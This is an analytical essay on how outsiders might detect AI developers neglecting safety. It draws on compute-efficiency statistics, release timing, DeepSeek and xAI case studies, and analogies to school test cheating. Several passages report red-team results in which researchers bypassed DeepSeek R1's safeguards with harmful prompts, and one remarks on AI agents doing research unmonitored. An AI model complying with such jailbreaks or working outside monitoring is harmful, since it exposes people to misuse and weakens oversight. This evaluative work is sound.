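Models from the same developer also vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. After removing the developer and period effects, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile, and 186 times as much on a mathematics test. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) as possible reasons.

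Compute matters more at the frontier. The researchers split the scores of the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, into the contributions of the regression's terms. Compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. They conclude from this that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than either the shared gain or the developer effects.

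An observer should adjust for compute before suspecting a developer of reckless speed. GPT-4.5 scored 54 percentage points higher than Llama 2 70B, but the increase in compute was enough to explain more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

The 80 to 90 percent figure comes from splitting up the scores of two models released far apart in time, with very different amounts of compute, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between two current rivals is due to compute. Compute explains only 32 percent of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and 45 percent among major developers. If two rivals have similar compute, most of the gap between them must come from something else. Neglect of safety is one possibility, but so are better data, better engineers and luck.

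### How large a trace neglect would leave

Suppose a developer moves all of its safety work, a share f of its total effort, to improving capabilities. Its capability effort grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − f), which is 1.25 if safety took 20 percent of the effort. If this makes its models 1.25 times as efficient with compute, a score of 50 percent would rise to about 52 percent in the regression.

The question is whether an outsider could notice such a gain among the ordinary differences between models. As an illustration, round the 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles to 40, and assume that efficiency follows a log-normal curve, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.563 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of efficiency is

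σ = ln(40) / 2.563 ≈ 1.44

A model one standard deviation above average is then about 4.2 times as efficient as the average model. If the average model scored 50 percent, the more efficient model would score about 62 percent with the same compute. Neglecting safety adds 2 points to a score that commonly varies by 12 points in either direction.

The likelihood ratio follows from comparing two bell curves. One describes careful developers' models, and the other has the same shape but sits slightly higher because of the gain from neglect. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is d = ln(1.25) / 1.44 ≈ 0.155. For a model that is z standard deviations above the careful average,

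likelihood ratio = e^(z·d − d²/2)

For a model one standard deviation above average in efficiency (z = 1), the likelihood ratio is about 1.15. An observer who thought there was a 30 percent chance of neglect should raise it to about 33 percent. If the model is two standard deviations above average, and so about 18 times as efficient as average, the ratio is still only 1.35, and the chance rises to 37 percent.

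Observing more models would help only slowly. If each model's deviation were independent of the others, the average gain from neglect would reach twice its margin of error after about 170 models from one developer. By then the observer could be confident that the developer was unusually efficient, but would still not know why.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and occasionally ten times as much. A developer that stopped spending a fifth of its effort on safety could put 1.25 times as much into its other work, which would therefore have about the same visible effect as one small technical discovery.

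### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The least certain assumption is that effort converts directly into compute efficiency. The two are in different units. Adding a quarter more researchers to a team may produce much less than a quarter more efficiency, especially if they are waiting for computers to run their experiments. On the other hand, the extra effort could speed up the rate at which the developer finds improvements, and the gains would then build up. If a developer would otherwise have improved its efficiency 7.5-fold over some period, a rate 25 percent faster would add a further factor of

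7.5^0.25 ≈ 1.65

With this larger gain, a model one standard deviation above average has a likelihood ratio of about 1.34, which raises a 30 percent suspicion to 36 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the average efficiency of careful developers. In practice, the observer averages over developers whose safety effort is unknown. If many of them neglect safety, this average will be higher than the average for careful developers, and a neglectful developer will look more ordinary.

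The 40-fold gap describes models from the same developer, so it suits an observer who compares a new model with that developer's earlier ones. It is too narrow for comparing different developers, because developer effects would widen the spread and push the ratio closer to 1. But the gap also covers small and specialised models, and the spread may be narrower at the frontier. The following table repeats the calculation for a 1.25-fold gain, using the rounded gap from Mertens and colleagues and two narrower, hypothetical gaps. Each percentage is the chance of neglect after the evidence, for an observer who began at 30 percent.

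| Gap between 10th and 90th percentiles | Model one standard deviation above average | Model two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | Ratio 1.15, chance 33% | Ratio 1.35, chance 37% |
| 4-fold | Ratio 1.39, chance 37% | Ratio 2.10, chance 47% |
| 2-fold | Ratio 1.62, chance 41% | Ratio 3.70, chance 61% |

With a twofold gap in efficiency between models, a model only 1.7 times as efficient as average would make neglect more likely than not. But the relevant gap is the one an outsider observes, which includes errors in the outsider's compute estimates. If estimates for closed models are often wrong by a factor of two, the observed gap must be more than twofold, however similar the models are.

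Efficiency also seems to differ between frontier developers by more than the 1.25-fold gain in question. In the regression on the major developers' larger models, the coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 1.8 times as efficient as Anthropic and 4 times as efficient as Google. Those figures depend on uncertain compute estimates and shouldn't serve as a ranking. Still, an observer would have to account for these much larger differences before attributing a 1.25-fold advantage to neglect of safety.

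### Releasing a model sooner

Neglecting safety can make a developer faster even if it diverts no effort to other work, because the developer can skip safety tests that delay a release. If a model is ready in March but spends twelve weeks in testing, the public first sees it in June. Skipping the tests doesn't improve the model, but the public gets it earlier, when competing models are weaker.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a developer keeps pace with that trend, releasing its models twelve weeks sooner is worth

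14 × 12/52 ≈ 3.2 points

If a developer cut twelve weeks of testing, its best public model at any given date would be about 3.2 points better than it would otherwise have been. In September 2026, the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were only 2 points apart, or a little over seven weeks of progress at that rate. Twelve weeks less testing could therefore have put either company in first place.

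The regression would usually miss a developer skipping a wait to release a model twelve weeks earlier. It groups models into periods of nine months to a year, so the earlier release date would most often fall in the same period. The model's compute and test score wouldn't change either, so its unexplained progress would stay the same. To detect the skipped wait, an observer would have to compare scores with precise release dates.

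Skipping the wait for tests also produces a different pattern over time. If a developer works on its next model while the current one is being tested, dropping the tests produces a single jump of 3.2 points, and the developer then improves at the same rate as before. If it later brings the tests back, its public progress will appear to stall for twelve weeks, and an observer could mistake greater care for technical trouble. Skipping tests saves time with every generation only if testing holds up work on the next model.

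A jump of this size is easier to see than the effect of diverted effort. In early September 2026, Epoch AI's trend stood at about 165, and the 90 percent prediction interval for the next record-setting model ran from about 162 to 171. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 2.7 points. A developer that had skipped twelve weeks of testing would then be about twice as likely as a careful one to release a record-setting model 3.2 points above the trend. Seeing such a model would raise a 30 percent suspicion of neglect to about 47 percent. These figures assume that neglectful developers skip twelve weeks and careful ones follow the trend.

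The ranking alone is much weaker evidence, because the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the gap between the leaders. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, a score of 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Two models can still be compared when their intervals overlap, because their scores can share some of the same errors. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the statistical method Epoch has since adopted, which compares models directly.

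Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September. By 23 October its score had risen to 166, the same as Google's new Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That 2-point rise was as large as the September gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also tied GPT-6 Astra for the top score.

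An observer can't tell from a score and release date, however precise, whether a developer skipped its tests or ran them faster or alongside training. The observer would also need to know when the model was ready for testing and what the developer did with it before release. Some of this may appear in press reports of shortened testing or in the documents developers publish with their models, but none of it is in the index.

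## Other explanations for unusually fast progress

Besides neglect of safety, at least nine things could make a developer's model unusually efficient. Most can have a larger effect than the 1.25-fold gain in the earlier example, where a developer moved a fifth of its effort from safety to capabilities. Some also leave traces that neglect would not, which an observer can look for.

### Compute, staff and automated research

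The developer may have used more compute than outsiders think. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of outside estimates, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and says this spending is growing fourfold a year. If the compute in a developer's training runs grows that fast, an estimate six months out of date is too low by a factor of two. In the regression described earlier, doubling compute raises a score of 50 percent to about 56 percent, roughly three times the improvement from the 1.25-fold gain.

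Large amounts of compute are hard to hide because they require chips, buildings, electricity and money. Epoch AI estimates how many chips five leading developers use. Such estimates are less reliable for Chinese developers, some of which may smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Even a perfect chip count wouldn't show how much compute went into one model, because developers use most of their compute for experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay on how developers with little compute compete.

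A developer may also progress faster because it has better researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at China's DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power. But pay is only a rough guide to talent, and a poor guide to how much that talent speeds up a developer's progress. Outsiders can follow job postings and departures but can't easily judge the quality of a team.

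AI systems may be doing more of the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures what goes into the research and not what comes out of it. If AI makes a share a of the research k times as fast, the research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

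If AI assistance doubles the speed of half the work, the whole gets done 1.33 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast, because the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would take as long as before. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from AI research assistance to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. If these gains grow, a developer's progress should accelerate from one model to the next, which a single reduction in safety work wouldn't cause. But outsiders depend on the developer for most of the evidence.

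### Discovering, copying and distilling

According to Amodei, better algorithms or data can improve a model as much as 1.2 to ten times more compute would. If the developer publishes its method and others get the same benefit from it, an observer has good evidence for this explanation. An observer can't tell from test scores whether fast progress came from an unpublished method or from neglecting safety.

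Developers with little compute have a strong incentive to find efficient methods, but Epoch AI doubts that they find them faster than rivals with more compute. Testing an idea takes compute, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. One example is the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models.

Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower already knows the goal is reachable and often has clues about how to reach it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own, some with several times less training compute.

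Copying is a good explanation for how a developer catches up with the leaders, but a poor explanation for how it overtakes them. A developer that advances by copying should slow down as it approaches the leaders, since there is less left to copy. It should also release comparable models later than they do, because even if it understood a rival's method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a new model. An outsider can check for both signs using release dates and test scores.

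A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, often called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this makes training several times as efficient, though probably less than ten times. The evidence for this is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it.

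Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The company that owns the stronger model may notice suspicious traffic, but outsiders usually have to rely on what it reports. They can look for uneven test results instead. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH, a mathematics test, but only 47 percent as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

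### Tuning, timing and luck

Uneven results can also mean that a developer has tuned its model to particular tests. The choice of test can greatly change how efficient a model appears. Epoch AI found that models distilled from R1 seemed to need several times less initial training compute to reach their scores on GPQA, but at least hundreds of times less to reach their scores on MATH. An outsider can check for tuning by giving the model questions its developer has never seen. If the model's advantage disappears on those questions, the developer's progress was not unusually fast.

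The timing of releases can make steady progress look uneven. A developer may finish a model, use it internally or offer it to a few customers, and release it to the public only when a rival launches something. To outsiders, the developer appears to stall and then jump ahead. For a twelve-week delay, the jump would be the 3.2 index points calculated earlier. If the model's training data ends months before its release, the model may have been ready for some time, though the developer may have spent that time testing it for safety.

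Luck matters too, because research bets and training runs can turn out better than anyone had reason to expect. Observers also tend to notice whichever developer is in front, and that developer is more likely to have been lucky. Suppose ten developers are equally good but, by chance, the efficiency of their models varies fourfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The luckiest developer would typically look about 2.3 times as efficient as the average. Its next model should be closer to the average, so an observer can test this explanation by waiting for that model.

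| Explanation | Possible size | Separate trace | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute than estimated | Twofold if the estimate is six months old and compute grows fourfold a year | Chips, data centres, electricity, spending | Partly; the total is easier to estimate than one model's share |
| Better algorithms or data | Usually about 1.2-fold, occasionally tenfold | Published methods that work for others | Yes if published, otherwise hardly |
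| Training on another model's outputs | Several-fold, probably under tenfold | Suspicious traffic, uneven scores | Partly; the best evidence belongs to the other developer |
| Ease of catching up | Several-fold in some reasoning models | Progress slows near the frontier | Yes, from dates and scores |
| Stronger staff | No good estimate | Hiring, pay, departures | Partly; numbers are easier to see than quality |
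| AI doing research | 1.33-fold if half the work goes twice as fast | Progress accelerates over several models | Hardly, without the developer's data |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Over a hundredfold on one narrow test | Weak results on new tests | Yes, with unseen questions |
| Timing of releases | About 3.2 index points for twelve weeks | A stall followed by a jump | Partly, from the model's knowledge and documents |
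| Luck | About 2.3-fold for the luckiest of ten in the example | The next model falls back | Yes, but only by waiting |

These effects can multiply. A developer with twice the estimated compute, a threefold gain from distillation and a 1.2-fold gain from one routine discovery would look 7.2 times as efficient as expected, even if it had cut no safety work.

Confirming one of these explanations doesn't rule out neglect, however. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer neglects safety and, independently, a 30 percent chance that it has a hidden technical advantage. The observer also thinks the probability of unusually fast progress is 10 percent with neither, 15 percent with neglect alone, 60 percent with the advantage alone and 65 percent with both. Fast progress then raises the chance of neglect from 20 to 23 percent. If the observer confirms the technical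 advantage, the chance falls to 21 percent, close to the original 20. If the observer rules the advantage out, it rises to 27 percent.

Automation and neglect of safety may not be independent explanations in practice. A developer that hands its research to AI agents without monitoring them gains speed from automation while neglecting safety.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o with relatively little extra training.

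Neglecting safety could explain only a small part of a tenfold gap, because a 1.25-fold gain from dropping safety work would still leave an eightfold gap.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used more compute than it reported. R1 is an open model, so anyone can confirm that it uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Given that number, Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens of training text under the standard formula. Outsiders can't count those tokens, and the formula doesn't cover failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how little R1 cost are overstated, but still estimates that R1 took far less compute to train than o1 did.

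The evidence for better algorithms is stronger, because DeepSeek published its methods. One, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed. Another, group relative policy optimisation, trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, without needing a second model to judge them.

DeepSeek also had the advantage of following o1. Other developers built reasoning models soon afterwards, so DeepSeek's speed was less exceptional than it first seemed. Stronger staff is a less likely explanation, at least judging by pay.

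Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic competes with all three, but it can see Claude's traffic, so its accusation is stronger evidence than a rival's general complaint. The accusation doesn't show how much R1 gained from the practice. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, points out that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale learning by trial and error, which copying outputs can't fully replace.

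Tests of R1's safeguards provide more direct evidence about safety than its efficiency does. In January 2025, security researchers at Cisco attacked R1 with 50 harmful prompts from a standard test set and got past its safeguards every time. They succeeded 26 percent of the time against a preview version of o1, but 96 percent against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken far more compute to train than R1. In this comparison, then, weak safeguards were not limited to the unusually efficient model.

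The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The US government regards China as a competitor, but Cisco's results support the agency's finding.

An observer would expect these results if DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards, but couldn't tell from them how much effort it made or whether making less effort sped up its progress. An observer could have learned of the weakness without knowing anything about R1's training compute.

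### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, is nearly the opposite case. In February 2026, two former employees told The Verge that it did almost no safety work and was still behind its competitors (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). One said xAI had let its safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. He said the company was "iterating really fast" but remained "stuck in the catch-up phase". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers put changes straight into the public product, for a long time without human review.

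The Washington Post had reported similar problems earlier that month. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two people who said that for most of 2025 only two or three employees worked on preventing major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Two or three people is more than "zero", but still very few for a company competing with the leading developers.

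The former employees may have had grievances, and because most are anonymous, the same people could have spoken to both newspapers. Devin Kim, a former engineer, has since made a related claim under his own name. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which he alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

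Musk replied on X that xAI had no safety department because "everyone's job is safety", and that such departments were powerless and existed to reassure outsiders. He said that Tesla made the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket without safety teams. The blogger thezvi reproduces the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and objects that both companies do have specialised safety staff and that Musk didn't address the claim about unreviewed changes.

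A company could spread safety work across all its staff, so the absence of a safety department isn't proof of neglect. But Musk offered no figures or examples of this work at xAI, and xAI didn't answer the Washington Post's detailed questions. Siddiqui and colleagues did find that xAI had begun recruiting more safety staff after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people.

Musk gave a different reason for the departures, saying that xAI had parted with some people in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). A month later he said that the company "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

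Several things besides safety could have held xAI back. Field's sources described infighting over priorities and a reluctance to try anything that competitors hadn't already done. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that half of the company's twelve founders had left by February, including Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok left after SpaceX bought xAI. Compute doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

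If the former employees are right, a developer can neglect safety without gaining a lead, so an observer can't treat slow progress as proof of care. Neglect may still have sped xAI up. Musk founded the company in 2023, years after its main rivals started, and it might have been further behind if it had done more safety work.

The benefit may also have included more users. Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, and the company loosened its restrictions on sexual content. Average daily downloads rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January 2026 compared with the same period in December, as the controversy over Grok's images grew. Publicity and a new model may have contributed to this commercial gain, which an observer looking only at capability scores would have missed.

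### Whether reckless developers are also incompetent

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that cutting corners often helps companies compete. The page is a reply to some people who find xAI's difficulties reassuring. They reason that if the most reckless companies are also the least competent, those companies should fall behind before they can do much harm.

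The page's main examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were under pressure to deliver better products sooner and more cheaply, and both are still among the largest companies in their industries. Another of its examples is xAI, which won a US defence contract in July 2025 while Grok was causing public scandals.

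These examples show that reckless companies don't always fail, but not how often they succeed. Volkswagen and Boeing were already large enough to survive enormous penalties, and people are less likely to remember a small company that cut corners and collapsed. Poor management can also cause both technical failure and weak safety work, so the two would occur together more often than by chance.

A developer can cause harm without leading the field. While its developer was still trying to catch up, Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, according to a campaign group cited by Siddiqui and colleagues.

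Strong performance should raise suspicion of neglect only if neglectful developers are more likely than careful ones to perform well. Suppose 30 percent of neglectful developers reach the frontier, compared with 20 percent of careful ones. Reaching it then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 30 percent suspicion of neglect to 39 percent. If the two figures are reversed, because well-run companies tend to be good at both safety and research, the ratio is 0.67 and the suspicion falls to 22 percent. Volkswagen and Boeing fit the first assumption and the former employees' account of xAI fits the second, but three companies are far too few to settle which is more common among AI developers.

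## How hidden corner-cutting has been detected in other fields

Researchers studying schools, medicines and workplaces have compared far more than three cases to infer conduct that nobody had admitted. They didn't have to wait for a disaster and then read internal records, as investigators did after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers and school administrators who had falsified their pupils' test results. They had each pupil's answer to every question on a standard multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics in Chicago's public schools. Their data covered more than 40,000 classes in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000.

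One sign of cheating was a jump in scores that didn't last. Pupils whose teacher has corrected their answers haven't learned anything extra, so they should improve unusually little the next year. Pupils who had a talented teacher should keep part of their gain. For each class, the researchers calculated

score = g1² + (1 − g2)²

Here g1 is the class's rank for improvement that year and g2 is the same pupils' rank for improvement the next year, both on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 1.71, but it scores only 1.06 if it is at the 60th the next year.

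The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might correct many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, leaving identical blocks. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

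Either sign can have an innocent cause, but the two are only weakly related among honest classes. If they were entirely unrelated, 1 in 400 classes (5 percent of 5 percent) would be in the top 5 percent on both, but in Chicago more than 1 in 100 were.

Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes had cheated by first measuring how often test scores jumped temporarily in classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles for suspicious answers, where they expected little cheating. They used that pattern to predict how often jumps would occur in the most suspicious classes without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes cheated each year, depending on the cutoffs. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and repeated the analysis, the excess disappeared.

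Cheating also rose when the incentive to cheat increased. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and holding back pupils with low scores. Among classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the share suspected of cheating by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1 percent. The share did not change significantly among stronger classes, which the policies barely threatened.

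Jacob and Levitt then altered real answer sheets to see what their method would miss. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half a class, it caught the cheating a little over half the time. It flagged only 2 percent of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by the same amount. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 25, compared with 1.15 for an AI model whose efficiency is one standard deviation above average. But if 5 percent of classes with such gains had cheated, only about 57 percent of the flagged classes would have cheated. When the researchers corrected just three answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught only 4 percent of cases, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a class had not cheated.

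### Testing the suspects again

The head of the Chicago schools, Arne Duncan, read this work and invited the researchers to help choose classes for a retest in spring 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results. Specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and closely guarded the answer sheets. The researchers suspected cheating in 76 of the classes. The rest were controls, chosen either at random or because they had made large gains without suspicious answers.

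The table gives the reading results in the district's standard units. A typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Type of class | Gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without unusual gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

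Pupils may have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, but that should have lowered the controls' scores too. More than 80 percent of the classes in the first row lost more than seven points, and none in the third row did. The difference was smaller in mathematics, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and the classes with large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3.

The district opened investigations into 29 classes. The researchers estimated that around 200 classes cheated each year, but the budget covered at most 120 retests, and some principals and parents refused to allow them. Four of the retested classes were chosen because of anonymous tips, and the statistics alone would not have selected any of them. Their reading scores fell by 6.8 points, which suggests that the tips revealed something the statistics had missed.

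Later researchers found weaknesses in the method. Qin (2016), in *Multilevel Detection of Possible Test Tampering Through Erasure Analysis*, criticizes Jacob and Levitt for only partly reporting how often their simulations caught cheats and accused the innocent. Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, studied a district where cheating may have gone on in some schools for eight years before an investigation. Pupils whose scores had always been false showed no sudden jump, so the researchers counted answers that had been erased and changed from wrong to right. Counting erasures misses teachers who gave out the answers before or during the test.

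Qin describes simulations in which Skorupski and Egan tested a cheating-detection method that followed groups of pupils over three tests. The method detected 71 percent of cheating at the second test and all of it at the third, but only 7 percent at the first, because the baseline came from that test and already included the cheating. A developer that has always neglected safety would be similarly hard to detect from changes in its performance.

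### Pressure at a known moment

If researchers know when people are under pressure, they can also look for hidden corner-cutting by comparing those times with others.

Investors punish companies that miss analysts' profit forecasts. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). A manager who expects to fall slightly short can meet the forecast by working staff harder or cutting spending. Companies that only just meet their forecasts should therefore include many that did so.

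Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found significantly higher injury and illness rates at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. They used US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records for individual workplaces, which covered 14 years according to EHS Today's *Financial Goals Directly Impact Employee Safety* (2017). The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which gave the researchers a second sign of corner-cutting.

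Ozel put the increase in injuries at 10 to 15 percent in a university press release, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017). The trade publication EHS Daily Advisor reports 12 percent in *Does Management at Your Company Choose Profits Over Protection?*

Comparing companies on both sides of the forecast is the strongest part of the design. If injuries rose simply because successful companies had more work, they should have been most common at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts, and they weren't. But companies weren't assigned to these groups at random. Employers also record the injuries they report to the government, and a company that cuts corners on safety may do the same with its records. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the paper has prompted multiple studies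 of financial pressure and workplace safety, though studying a related question is not the same as replicating the original result.

The effect is an average, so it is very weak evidence about any one company. Suppose a workplace would normally have 10 injuries a year and pressure raises this to 11.2. If injuries occur independently, a year with 12 injuries is only about 1.17 times as likely with the pressure as without it. Two groups would each need about 600 injuries for a 12 percent difference between them to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

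The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs it approved just before those dates with drugs it approved at other times, and found that those approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Staff at the agency disputed the analysis.

Hurried reviews would explain such a pattern, but so would difficult cases, which take longer and so are more likely to be decided close to the deadline. The most useful comparison is with drugs approved shortly after the deadline. Those should be at least as difficult, but their reviewers had less reason to rush because they had already missed the date.

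### What frontier AI lacks

Statistical detection works best when there are many comparable cases, a known moment when pressure rises, a second, independent trace of the behavior, outcomes that someone else records, and a way to check suspected cases. Only the Chicago researchers had something close to all five, and they had help from the school district. An outsider studying AI developers has much less to work with.

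The shortage of cases is the hardest problem to fix. If five leading developers each release four major models a year, flagging the most suspicious 5 percent of the 20 releases will always flag exactly one, even if every developer is careful. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models, but most are small, and testing that is adequate for a small model could be neglect for a frontier model. Chicago's teachers also gave the same test to similar pupils each year, whereas each new generation of AI models can bring dangers that earlier tests didn't cover.

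A developer's unexplained progress is one weak sign of neglect. A second sign adds much only if it is unrelated to the first among careful developers. A thin safety report may not meet this condition, because a young company could progress quickly because it is catching up and publish little because it has few staff. The two signs would then occur together without neglect, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate the evidence. A better second sign would be specific to skipped safety work, such as a known flaw that a routine test would have caught.

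Some outcomes already have independent records. Cisco's attacks on DeepSeek's R1, for example, didn't depend on anything DeepSeek reported. Researchers could run the same set of attacks on every major model on its release day and publish all the results. Over time, the results could show a developer's safeguards weakening. They would not show how much work went into the safeguards, or how carefully the developer handled models it used only internally.

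Counting actual harm is less practical. Detecting an effect as large as the one on workplace injuries would take about 600 comparable incidents from hurried releases and about 600 from other releases. Fewer incidents would be enough to detect a larger effect, but researchers would still need to know which release caused each incident and how widely people had used that release, because a more popular model has more chances to cause harm.

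Investigating suspected cases requires authority as well as data. Chicago's school district could order a retest because it ran the schools. Outsiders can repeat a developer's published tests on a released model, which may expose a false result. But without access to internal records, they usually can't find out when the developer ran the tests or what it did with a bad result.

Dates when AI developers come under pressure are easier to find. Shareholders of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, compare results with forecasts, much like shareholders of the companies Caskey and Ozel studied. But quarterly results give only four observations a year for each company. Rivals' launches are more frequent, and their dates are public.

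### A test around rivals' launches

If competition leads developers to cut safety work, they probably test models less thoroughly when they release them soon after a rival's launch. Researchers could check this by comparing those releases with the same developers' other releases.

To compare releases that came soon after a rival's launch with other releases, researchers would have to decide in advance which releases to include and how many days count as "soon". Suppose each developer has four rivals, and each rival launches four major models a year at random times. About 46 percent of releases would then come within two weeks after a rival's launch, and 73 percent within 30 days, which would leave few releases for comparison. Either window would miss a developer that rushed to release its model before a rival's expected launch.

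Researchers could score each release against a checklist of, say, 20 items. These might include whether the developer tested the final version, which dangerous capabilities it tested for, how long outside evaluators had access and whether the results came out on release day. The scorers shouldn't know about the rival's launch, since they might look harder for faults in a release they thought was rushed.

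The number of releases needed, if they divide about equally between the two groups, is roughly

N = 4 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the checklist scores, δ is the drop caused by pressure, and 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If σ is 3 items and δ is 2, the researchers need about 71 releases, or three and a half years' worth at 20 a year. If the drop is only 1 item, they need about 282 releases. Collecting those would take 14 years, and testing practices and legal requirements would change long before then.

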